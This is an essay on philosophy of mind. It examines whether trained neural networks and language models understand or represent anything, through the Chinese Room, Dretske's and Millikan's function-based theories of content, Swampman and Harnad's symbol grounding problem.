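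Searle could reply that even if a number in the learned rulebook has only one sensible interpretation, an observer still has to supply it. A coded telegram may have only one sensible reading, but the paper it is printed on doesn't understand it. However, the telegram has that reading because its sender meant something by it, whereas nobody meant anything by the numbers in the rulebook. If some of them do have only one sensible interpretation, something other than a writer's intention must explain why, and the training is the obvious candidate.

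### The Chinese gym

In 1990 *Scientific American* published Searle's article alongside *Could a Machine Think?* by Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience. Churchland and Churchland (1990) agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but held that his argument doesn't apply to neural networks. They argued that handling symbols by rules is just one skill that a network may or may not learn. They also noted that training can give a network a function that nobody can specify, if people can supply examples of it.

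Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one part of the network. Together they give correct answers in Chinese, but none of them knows any Chinese, and Searle says the whole system has no way to learn what the words mean. He adds that a single machine working step by step can compute anything that many parts can compute in parallel, so if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese just by doing the computation, a network doesn't either.

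Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. They also object that the gym is too small. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with an average of more than 10^3 connections each, so with one person for each connection the gym would need at least 10^14 people, the populations of over 10,000 Earths. A network with 70 billion weights would need the populations of only a little over eight Earths. If people did copy a brain this way, the Churchlands think we should assume by default that the result could think.

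Searle is right that his argument also applies to networks. The GPT-1 manual illustrates this, since one patient person with a pencil could do everything the model does. But the Churchlands are right that each man's ignorance shows little about whether the whole gym understands. In a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knew it at the time.

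Searle grants that a large enough gym might have mental features that no man in it has, but insists that they would have nothing to do with the computation. This assumes that form is not sufficient for content, which the Churchlands think begs the question. They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electricity and magnetism can't be sufficient for light. But the magnet is moving too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10^15. The Chinese Room may likewise seem to lack understanding only because of how people imagine it.

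Searle rejects the comparison because electromagnetic waves have physical powers that scientists can investigate, whereas 0s and 1s as such have none, apart from causing the next step of the program. He regards it as a logical truth that formal symbols are not the same as mental contents. If so, the room illustrates the point but is not evidence for it. Someone who thinks that content consists in the right organisation of symbols will not accept it as a logical truth.

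*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) suggests a more modest use for the argument. Anyone who thinks the system understands has to explain how it could when the man handling the symbols does not, but his failure to understand does not prove that the system fails too.

### AI without if-then rules

Critics often object that Searle's Chinese Room no longer describes how AI works. The man in the room follows explicit instructions for arranging squiggles, and a language model contains no such list. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) contrasts the room's explicit rules with learned weights and patterns of activation, but still classes both as rule-based processing. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) updates the room by giving the man only a dictionary of which words tend to follow which. The paper uses this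 version to illustrate its claim that language models lack causal models of the world and of other people. But a trained network can contain more than such a dictionary, as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows.

Searle would call the complaint irrelevant. All that matters to him is that a person could carry out the steps without understanding Chinese, which is as true of multiplying weights as of following if-then rules. In 1990 he wrote that his argument "applies to any computational system." Ten years earlier he had applied it to a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and still not understanding a word of Chinese.

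Havlík argues that trained networks are evidence against Searle, because they show that recognising faces and using language are not specifically biological abilities. But Searle assumed that his room gave perfect answers, so a machine that really gives such answers is consistent with his argument. He also held that simulating something is different from duplicating it, since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. That doesn't hold for everything, because a simulated calculation is a calculation, and if a computer simulates a mathematician writing a valid proof, the proof is valid. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like calculation, and better performance by machines won't settle that disagreement.

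The change in technology corrects a misleading picture that readers may have of the rulebook as something like Block's table of conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) examines what the book would have to contain. A Chinese speaker could ask for four times thirty-seven, or for the product of any other two numbers, so no list of answers would be long enough. The book needs general methods, which let it answer questions its author never considered. In a learned rulebook, training has to find those methods, but it may instead find shortcuts that fail on longer numbers.

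### Training inside the room

The man could also produce the rulebook himself. He starts with random weights, written in pencil, and a huge supply of Chinese text, and carries out the training by hand, one prediction and adjustment at a time. With about 20 pieces of text per weight, a figure given in *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots*, a network with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 trillion pieces. The predictions alone would take

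1.4 trillion × 140 billion ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

or about 450,000 times the age of the universe at one operation a second. The adjustments would take longer still.

Suppose the man learns no Chinese from the symbols. He follows the same instructions throughout, but the room, which at first produced gibberish, now gives fluent answers. Searle said that the gym had no way to learn what Chinese words mean. This room has learned something that the man has not, whether or not it has learned what the words mean. Similarly, MENACE can improve at noughts and crosses while its operator gets no better at the game. A whole system can therefore acquire an ability that the only person in it lacks. This helps Searle's critics only a little, because MENACE acquires its ability without understanding anything.

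### The systems reply

Searle's critics most often reply that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the larger system made up of the man, the rulebook and the paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle also thinks his critics' only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks a stomach understands anything.

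The philosopher Jack Copeland replies that part of a person may be able to do something the person can't. For example, parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most cricketers couldn't. A learned rulebook strengthens this reply. A man who had memorised 70 billion weights would have no idea which of them mattered to a particular answer. If some pattern in his calculations corresponded to hamburgers, he couldn't find it, even though it was in his head. He could truthfully report that he didn't understand Chinese, but that would be poor evidence about what else was going on in his head.

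Searle also considered the suggestion that the man has two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are very different, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. Researchers can check whether his description of the Chinese subsystem fits a learned rulebook, and it fits large language models badly. A feature inside Claude responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, so the model had done more than link one string of symbols to the next.

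*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* criticises the systems reply for giving no way to locate or measure the understanding. Findings like this partly meet the criticism by identifying mechanisms that could be involved, and nobody has found comparable mechanisms in a stomach. Searle would say that a feature is just one more symbol, and the experiments don't show that he is wrong. They support the systems reply with some evidence of how the system is organised, but they don't show that it has original intentionality.

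### The virtual mind reply

On another view, a running program might create a new mind, which would have the understanding and be distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as a video game creates characters distinct from the console. David Cole, a philosopher who defends this reply, imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not give the man's height or breakfast. One program might also answer in Chinese and in Korean as two people with different memories, each of whom denies knowing the other's language. Neither the man nor the system could be identical to both of them. Cole concludes that if the program creates any understanding, someone other than the man has it.

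Searle comes closest to answering the virtual mind reply in his discussion of subsystems, where he adds that the Chinese subsystem is simply part of the English one and does meaningless work under English instructions. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that people could, by carrying out the steps of a program, create an understanding that does not involve their own consciousness. But Maudlin thinks Searle has not adequately answered the virtual mind reply.

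If programmers wrote the rulebook, a sceptic can easily explain the Chinese speaker as a character they made up, as a novelist would, down to what the speaker ate for breakfast. Nobody chose such details one by one for a learned rulebook, although developers often train a model towards a particular personality. The sceptic can still say that the model has learned to continue a text as the Chinese speaker would. Language models can do this for many characters with incompatible memories, which fits Cole's claim that the speaker and the system are distinct. But a novelist can also write two incompatible characters without creating two minds. Training makes it harder to credit the character to an author, but it doesn't show that the character has a mind.

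## Whether learning gives a machine's states their own meaning

Training shaped all the numbers in a learned rulebook without anyone assigning them meanings. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that the right kind of learning can give a state inside an animal or a machine a meaning of its own. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that he agreed with Searle that handling symbols by their shape is not enough for a mind, and asked what a builder would have to add.

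### Meaning that makes a difference

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske argued that computers lack something essential to thinking. A computer's symbols mean something to its users, but he thought this kind of meaning doesn't affect what the computer does with them. If an accountant decides that a column of numbers stands for apples instead of pounds, the program adds it up the same way. For a machine to think, its states would need a meaning that doesn't depend on people's purposes, and that meaning would have to help explain what the machine does.

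Dretske (2000), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, adds that an explanation of such meaning can't presuppose minds, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. This rules out any theory on which a machine's states are about something because people interpret them that way, since interpreting requires a mind.

Dretske therefore looked for simple things that already point beyond themselves, such as a compass. Its needle indicates magnetic north but not where polar bears live, although they live in that part of the world. If they all moved south, the needle wouldn't follow them. Beliefs are selective in a similar way. *Dretske's Compass*, lecture notes from the same university, gives the example of someone who believes that Peter Parker is a student but denies that Spider-Man is, although they are the same person. Dretske took this selectiveness as a sign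 that even a compass has a simple kind of original intentionality.

That makes original intentionality very common, which Dretske accepted. The bigger problem is that a compass can't be wrong. If someone puts a magnet beside it, the needle accurately indicates the combined field of the magnet and the Earth, and only the hiker who reads it as north is mistaken. A theory of belief needs more than indication, because beliefs can be false.

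### Dretske's argument

Dretske's answer is that learning can give an indicator a function. His argument has five steps:

1. An internal state indicates some condition, which means that in normal circumstances it occurs only when the condition holds.
2. Learning gives the state control over some behaviour because it indicates that condition.
3. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the condition.
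4. Anything with a function can fail to perform it, so if the state occurs without the condition, it misrepresents.
5. Since nobody assigned this function, the state is about the condition in its own right.

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Before the rat learns this, some state in its brain already occurs whenever the light is on, but the state doesn't make the rat press the bar. As the rat learns, the state comes to cause bar-pressing because it indicates the light. If a disturbance in the rat's brain later produces the same state in the dark, the rat presses the bar and gets no food. By Dretske's argument, this is an error whether or not an experimenter judges it to be one.

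The second step depends on Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell button is the triggering cause of the ringing. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the button rings the bell rather than opening the garage door. Dretske thinks meaning explains behaviour as a structuring cause, because what a state indicates explains how the state came to be connected to the behaviour.

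A thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature and controls the boiler, but an engineer connected the two after realising that the strip would be a good indicator. The strip's function therefore comes from the engineer's purposes and isn't the thermostat's own. The same is true of a program that someone writes by hand. Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, treats this as an obstacle to artificial intelligence, because he assumes that a state can govern behaviour because of its content only if the system acquired the state through suitable interaction with its surroundings. A machine that learns might meet this requirement.

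### A classifier during training

Suppose a small neural network is trained to sort photographs into wolves and huskies, using 100 photographs of each. Because of its random starting weights, one of its units is active whenever a large part of the picture is pale. The animal is standing in snow in 90 of the wolf photographs but only 10 of the husky photographs, so the unit is active for those 100.

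The network's output is its estimate of the probability that the animal is a wolf. At first the weight from the pale-picture unit to the output is zero, and the output is 0.5 for every photograph. The right answer is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky, so the output is 0.5 too low for each wolf and 0.5 too high for each husky. A standard training procedure changes the weight by the average of these errors, counting only photographs in which the unit is active (for the rest, the error is multiplied by zero). With a step size of 1, the change is

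(90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.2

From then on, a pale picture pushes the output towards "wolf". For another unit that is active for 50 wolves and 50 huskies, the change is

(50 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5) / 200 = 0

and it gains no influence. The first unit gained control over the output because it was a sign of wolves in the training photographs, much as Dretske's second step requires. If it now responds to a husky in the snow, the network has arguably misrepresented the husky as a wolf.

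A programmer could have written the same connection by hand, with an instruction to add 0.2 to the wolf score for any pale picture. The two programs would give the same answers. But the programmer's connection exists because the programmer believed that wolves are often found in snow, and it would exist even if that belief were false. The trained connection can form without anyone having such a belief.

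The example does not fit Dretske's first step perfectly, since one in ten of the photographs that activate the unit shows a husky. Loosening the step to allow for unreliable indicators raises a problem about how indication and function fit together. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory. A useful warning signal, for instance, may be unreliable. If a training score penalises a missed tumour a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm, the network may learn to raise the alarm over scans that are nearly always healthy. We would naturally say that the alarm has the function of detecting tumours, even though it usually goes off when there is no tumour.

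The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection. While a state is still acquiring its function, it can't yet misrepresent anything, so Dretske needs a point at which learning ends and errors become possible. Fodor asked what would mark that point. Many neural networks have a fairly clear one, because developers stop training and fix the weights before release. But the last few adjustments usually change a network very little, and it would be strange if they turned a response that didn't count as an error into one that did. Functions more plausibly develop gradually, in which case there will be a period when it is unclear whether a state misrepresents anything.

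### Millikan's functions

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, also explains content by function, but doesn't require each individual to learn. She gave a historical definition of function in 1984 and defended it in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why there are more of them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why people can say something is wrong with it.

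Millikan's theory offers an answer to Kripke's claim that a slipping gear counts as a malfunction only because of what the designer wanted. In her theory, the standard can come from history instead. A heart can fail to do what hearts were selected for, even though natural selection has no intentions.

Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics, and several have extended them to machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that function can explain content in AI systems as well as in animals, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection. Training keeps weights that reduce errors, as evolution keeps traits that help animals reproduce, so the contribution a group of weights made to reducing errors could be its function. In evolution, some variants reproduce more than others, while training usually adjusts a single network by calculating which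 way to move each weight. This difference probably doesn't matter for function, since in both cases past success explains why a feature is there.

Having a function is not enough to give a state content, though, since hearts have a function but aren't about anything. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Millikan holds that a state with content must serve its function partly by corresponding to something outside the system, and such a function is hard to find when a model is trained only to predict missing words. The case is stronger for a classifier of animal photographs, because whether its answers were right during training depended on which animal was in front of the camera.

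*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that these theories explain what content a state has in a system that already uses its states, but not how a system first comes to be organised to use them. The engineers organised the wolf network in this way when they connected its units to an output and treated the output as an answer. The theories could therefore be right about what the network's states mean without fully explaining why they mean anything.

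### States that come ready-made

In *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Paul McNamara replied to Dretske by distinguishing between a machine acquiring a state that represents something and a state it already has coming to represent something. He argued that only the second needs to depend on experience, so engineers could build in a state that means nothing at first but is "destined" to acquire a predictable meaning once the machine is at work.

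In the wolf network, an engineer might set the weight from the pale-picture unit to 0.2 by hand before training begins. Training would reduce the weight if the unit proved useless, but would keep it, and probably increase it, if the unit proved useful. Past success would then explain why the connection is still there, though not how it got there. Dretske can accept this with little change to his view, since the machine still needs a history of interaction before its states mean anything. But it does mean that a rule written by hand can later acquire content.

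A network that took months to train can be copied in seconds, and the copy has never learned anything. Dretske would have trouble allowing its states any content, because he held that a newly made artefact could acquire original intentionality but not start out with it. He also denied that concepts or beliefs could be innate. Daniel Dennett objected that if learning can give a state a function during an animal's life, natural selection should be able to do the same over the life of a species, since it also works by trial and error. If Dennett is right, an animal can inherit meaningful states from ancestors that had the relevant successes, and a copied network can inherit them from the trained network.

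Developers also routinely save a network's weights in a file and load them onto many machines, so people who use a chatbot are talking to copies. Even restarting a single computer copies the weights from storage back into working memory. If copying removed the meaning of a network's states, restarting the machine would too. Millikan's theory avoids this result, because it explains a copy's functions by the success of what it was copied from.

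### Swampman

A thing with no such history is a more serious problem. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson argued that Swampman could not recognise them, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no beliefs.

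The machine equivalent would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained one. Even for a network with only 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, the chance of getting a particular set is about 1 in 10^4,816. But it is possible, and the random network would sort photographs exactly as well as the trained one. If content depends on history, only the trained network's states are about anything, even though no one could tell the two networks apart by examining them.

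Many people find this hard to accept, especially for Swampman, who would cry out if someone stepped on his foot. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends the historical theories by examining the intuition that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. That rule is reliable because the world rarely produces imitation ducks by accident, a condition the Swampman story removes. It would also be much less obvious what Swampman meant if he appeared on a planet whose inhabitants spoke a language with a different syntax. These points weaken the intuition, but they don't show that Swampman has no thoughts.

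*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a compromise by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content when he was created, but holds that they could acquire it as his experiences began to shape his responses. A network whose weights were right by chance could acquire content in the same way if it were trained further, but not if its weights stayed fixed and nobody selected it for what it did.

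Whichever view of Swampman is right, he is a poor analogy for a copied network. He resembles Davidson only by coincidence, whereas the copy has its weights because the original's training produced them.

### Goals and labels that people choose

People selected the wolf photographs, labelled them and decided what counted as a good score. One could therefore argue that the network's states, like MENACE's beads, have only the meaning people gave them.

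This is a good argument about the output, because if the engineers had swapped the labels, the number that now means "probably a wolf" would have meant "probably a husky". It is less convincing about the pale-picture unit, because nobody assigned that unit a function. The unit came to influence the output even though the engineers wanted a network that recognises wolves by their bodies. If they had known about the unit, they would probably have collected different photographs.

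In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton rejects the more general assumption that an artefact's function depends on what its maker intended. She argues that artefacts get their functions from a history of selection, as Millikan thinks hearts do. If she is right, a function isn't automatically borrowed from people just because they were involved in producing it. Guide-dog trainers also choose the goals, the rewards and the signals, but nobody concludes that a trained dog's perception of the kerb it stops at is about the kerb only because of the trainer.

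The comparison with dogs and rats is limited because a hungry rat needs food whether or not an experimenter is interested in what it learns, while a classifier needs nothing and isn't harmed by a low score. Anyone who thinks a state can have meaning for a system only if things can go well or badly for that system will therefore deny that the wolf network's states have meaning for the network. But neither Dretske's five steps nor Millikan's definition of function includes harm to the system, so this would be an additional requirement that needs its own defence.

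### Wolves, snow or pale pixels

Even if training gives the unit some content, it is unclear what that content is. The unit could be about wolves, snow or merely pale pixels. These readings match on most of the training photographs but differ on what counts as a mistake.

| Photograph | The unit | If it is about wolves | If it is about snow | If it is about pale pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Active | Right | Right | Right |
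| Husky in snow | Active | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Husky on a white beach | Active | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Wolf on dark grass | Inactive | Wrong | Right | Right |

If the unit's activity means "pale pixels", it is never wrong. This is the same problem as with the compass, because a state that can't be wrong can't misrepresent. Biologists and philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which a frog snaps at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from the frog's eye was wrong if it means "fly", but right if it means "small dark moving thing", in which case any mistake came later.

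Salay, in *An Unconventional Look at AI*, defends something like the pixel reading. She argues that a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs deals only with pixels, and that the distinction between cats and dogs exists only for the people observing the program. But a frog's brain also receives only nerve signals, and nobody infers that frogs can detect only nerve signals. Salay's reply is that animals perceive and interact with whole objects over time, whereas a classifier never interacts with a cat. That difference is real, but it concerns what a system can do with an object, and it isn't obvious why a state could not be about something the system cannot act on. Astronomers think about distant galaxies, although, unlike the classifier, they interact with the world in many other ways.

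Function theories give different answers depending on which part of the history they emphasise. On Millikan's theory, a state is about the condition that explains why relying on it has succeeded. Frogs survived because the dark moving spots they swallowed were food, so the frog's signal is about food or flies rather than dark moving spots. Likewise, the unit is about wolves, since responding to snow improved the network's score only when the animal in the snow was a wolf. Dretske worried about giving states more content than the facts support. The unit indicates paleness most reliably, then snow, and it indicates wolves only within an unusual set of photographs.

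Experiments can narrow the options only partly. Researchers could show the network a white beach to find out whether the unit responds to snow in particular or to anything pale. But knowing what activates the unit wouldn't establish what it is about, just as knowing that lead pellets activate the frog's detector doesn't establish what that detector is about.

Some states inside larger networks, such as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, are much less ambiguous. The pictures and descriptions that activate this feature share no arrangement of pixels or letters, so an interpretation in terms of surface patterns would have to be a long list of unrelated items. Dretske made a similar point about animals that can recognise one thing by many different signs and can learn new ones, so that the list of signs keeps changing while the thing they indicate stays the same.

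### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett thinks it is a mistake to expect a definite answer in every case. In his essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a coin of the right size, weight and material, the machine enters a state that one might call "quarter detected". Someone then moves it to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same metal stock and affect the machine in the same way. If the local drinks company chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, that is now what the state is for, so its meaning has changed even though nothing inside the machine has, and an American quarter now counts as a fake.

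The wolf network could be reused in a similar way. Suppose a ski resort adopts the discarded network because it is good at finding photographs with snow in them. The network's response to a husky in the snow, which used to count as an error, would now count as correct.

Most philosophers would accept all this about a vending machine, because they think its intentionality is only derived. Dennett controversially claims that people are no different. He asks readers to imagine that they want to survive until the year 2401 by hibernating inside a robot. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, and may form alliances with other robots. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's apparent plans and beliefs get their meaning from the sleeper's purposes. Dennett argues that natural selection designed people in much the same way, as machines that preserve their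 genes, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, people's is too. He concludes that nothing has original intentionality, including human minds.

Dennett acknowledges that this seems backwards, since genes have no real purposes from which humans could derive theirs. He replies that natural selection can favour a design for a reason that nothing represents, as it favoured hearts because they circulate blood. Dretske or Millikan could draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If natural selection gives states their functions without anyone's intentions, those functions aren't borrowed from another mind, and "original" seems a fair word for them. To this extent, the two sides disagree about what to call a kind of meaning that both trace to history.

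They also disagree about whether there is always a fact about what a word or state means. Dennett imagines a tribe who say "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, all of which happens to be methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a different gas that also burns, and they call it glug. Many philosophers think there is a fact about whether this is a mistake, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no such fact, because nothing in the tribe's history or behaviour settles the matter. If he is right, there may also be no fact about whether the wolf network's unit is about wolves or snow.

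### Content that nobody can read

In Dretske's and Millikan's theories, what a state is about depends on how it came to be there and what it does. Neither theory requires that anyone be able to work out what the state is about. Suppose a network that reads brain scans relies on a measurement that psychiatrists have no name for. If training made the network rely on that measurement because it indicates some real feature of the brain, the network's state may be about that feature, even though no one could say what the feature is.

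Reading every weight might not reveal what a network's states mean either. The vending machine is the same inside in both countries, and a network that got its weights by chance can be identical to a trained one, so on these theories an observer also needs to know the history. If a company deletes its training data, the states keep their meaning, but the company may lose the best evidence of what they mean.

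A system may also be unable to tell what its own state means. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos evolved to do this because the eggs would otherwise hatch into rivals for the foster parents' attention. Something in the chick has the function of detecting those eggs, but the chick presumably doesn't know what that function is.

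## How learned symbols connect to the world

The wolf network receives photographs of real animals. A system that receives only words seems worse off. It can learn that "zebra" often appears near "stripes", but "stripes" is just another word. A system's symbols are grounded if something other than more symbols or an outside interpreter connects them to what they stand for. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine's symbols could become grounded.

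### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to other strings, never to what any of them means. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible for an adult learning a second language. Code-breakers do something similar with ancient languages, but they already have a first language and know what people tend to write about. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature as well would not help.

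Harnad's symbol grounding problem resembles the one Searle raised with the Chinese Room, but Harnad was more hopeful about machines. He criticized programs that follow explicit rules to handle symbols purely by their shape. Defenders of such programs replied that the symbols would have meaning once someone connected the program to the world in the right way, perhaps through a camera. Harnad answered that this greatly underestimates the task, because a camera delivers patterns of light and something still has to identify the objects in them, such as horses.

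### Horse plus stripes

Harnad's own solution starts with people's ability to tell two horses apart and to recognise both as horses. For the first ability, he proposed internal copies of the shapes that things cast on the eye, which the brain can compare. These copies aren't enough for recognising horses, because the shapes of horses blend gradually into those of donkeys and mules. Recognition requires a detector that ignores most of the shape and responds only to features that reliably separate horses from whatever people might confuse them with. The name "horse" is attached to this detector.

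Once a few names have a connection of this sort, others can get theirs through descriptions:

zebra = horse + stripes

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could identify one at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". The word "zebra" gets its grounding from the words "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad didn't think the detector alone gives "horse" a meaning. A system that produces the word whenever a horse appears is only sorting things. The name becomes a symbol when the system can also combine it with other names in statements, such as the one about zebras.

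The scheme needs a way to find the right features, and Harnad suggested a neural network. It would receive the copies along with feedback about the correct names, and adjust its weights until it stopped confusing horses with donkeys. The part of the system that grounds the symbols is therefore a learned rule that people may be unable to explain. Anyone can read the definition of "zebra", but it depends on a horse detector that may be opaque. Most people can likewise tell a horse from a donkey at a glance but would struggle to list the features they use.

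### Grounding without readability, and the reverse

A system is opaque if people have trouble explaining how it works, and ungrounded if its symbols aren't connected to the things they are supposed to stand for. A system can easily have one problem without the other.

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by searching a store of medical facts and rules. A doctor could read every rule, but the symbols in them were ungrounded because the program had no contact with patients. Someone typed in the symptoms, and "fever" stood for fever only because doctors used the word that way.

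A neural network that steers a robot can link words to objects and actions. Google's Gemini Robotics models, for example, learn from images, language, and a robot's joint positions and movements. Suppose such a network learns to pick up an apple when someone says "apple". Its success depends on where the apple is and what happens when the gripper closes. By Harnad's 1990 account, its word "apple" has at least the beginnings of a grounding, even if nobody can work out from the weights how the network recognises apples.

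The connection between the robot's network and apples does not depend on how well anyone can explain the network. Interpretability research can still provide evidence about grounding, for example by testing whether a network's response to "apple" depends on the fruit or on the bowl it usually sits in.

### Networks that learn from words

Language models don't fit neatly into Harnad's scheme. He credited neural networks with avoiding the symbol grounding problem, as long as nobody expects them to work as symbol systems. But he had in mind networks that receive sensory input, whereas a language model trained only on text receives symbols.

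In the programs Harnad criticised, the symbol for "red" could be any mark. A language model instead represents each word or part of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Red" therefore ends up closer to "orange" than to "Tuesday". The numbers reflect how people use words, so they are not arbitrary, but the model has no experience of anything red.

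A language model's training material is also close to what Harnad had dismissed in his footnote, in effect a whole literature and no first language, yet the model becomes fluent. This weakens some of Harnad's supporting evidence, though it doesn't refute his claim, which was about meaning. He took the absurd mistakes of the programs of his day to be symptoms of missing grounding. One program could describe a scene sensibly but failed to infer that a telephone stays where it is after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. Models trained on text alone have learned to avoid most mistakes of this kind.

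### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. In their best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself.

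Bender and Koller thought the octopus would manage small talk but fail when a message required knowledge of real objects. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, it would have no suitable answer. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer this sort of question plausibly. They therefore drop the prediction from their version of the story and suppose that the castaways might never notice the change. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the people reading them.

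That version is harder to refute but less informative, because what the octopus lacks might never show up in its answers. Bender and Koller predicted that it would. But an octopus that has overheard two people chatting has much less to learn from than a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, including instructions for building catapults, so their prediction may fail for the model even if it holds for the octopus.

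### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem. They ask whether a language model's vectors are about anything beyond patterns in language. The question is difficult partly because researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | "Paris" and the city |
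| Sensorimotor | A concept and a system's representations of sensations and movements | "Football" and the feel of kicking a ball |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What two speakers take each other to mean | Asking which Paris someone is talking about |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | "Fever" and MYCIN's medical rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. A definition, for example, links words to other words. Two speakers can agree on what they mean only if their thoughts are already about something, and the entries in a store of information need meanings of their own.

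They think the same is true of sensorimotor grounding, which many people expect to be the answer. To show this, they imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Millions of people have one from birth. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings, just as a language model learns to predict the next word. It links the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but it has never kicked anything. It has only recordings of other people's contact with the world, so in this respect it is like a language model.

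Harnad replies in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that they misunderstood him. He says that grounding a word requires the ability to recognise and handle the thing it refers to. If so, the network with the recordings is no counterexample, because it can't handle a football either. The example still counts against the view that adding pictures and sounds to a model's training data automatically grounds its words.

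### How training could secure reference

In the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding, which they take from the theories of function and learning history that Dretske and Millikan helped to develop:

1. The system's internal state carries information about something in the world.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

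They think a language model can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about the world after perceiving it and acting in it, so their text contains information about it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they have heard or read about it. They argue that a language model is connected to the world in the same way, through what other people have written.

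The argument for the second condition relies mainly on the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Suppose a model gives two answers when asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney". People instructed to favour truthful answers rank "Canberra" higher. A second network learns to predict such rankings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers score well with that network. Internal states that help produce "Canberra" survive this process because Canberra is in fact the capital. If the model later answers "Sydney", it has failed to perform a function its training gave it, and so has misrepresented the world.

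One weakness is that the score depends on what the raters believe. If most of them thought Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favour "Sydney". The states' function might therefore be to track people's opinions about Australia, much as the wolf network's unit might be about snow instead of wolves. Those opinions depend largely on Australia itself, though, so the objection makes it less clear what the states are about but doesn't show that they are about nothing.

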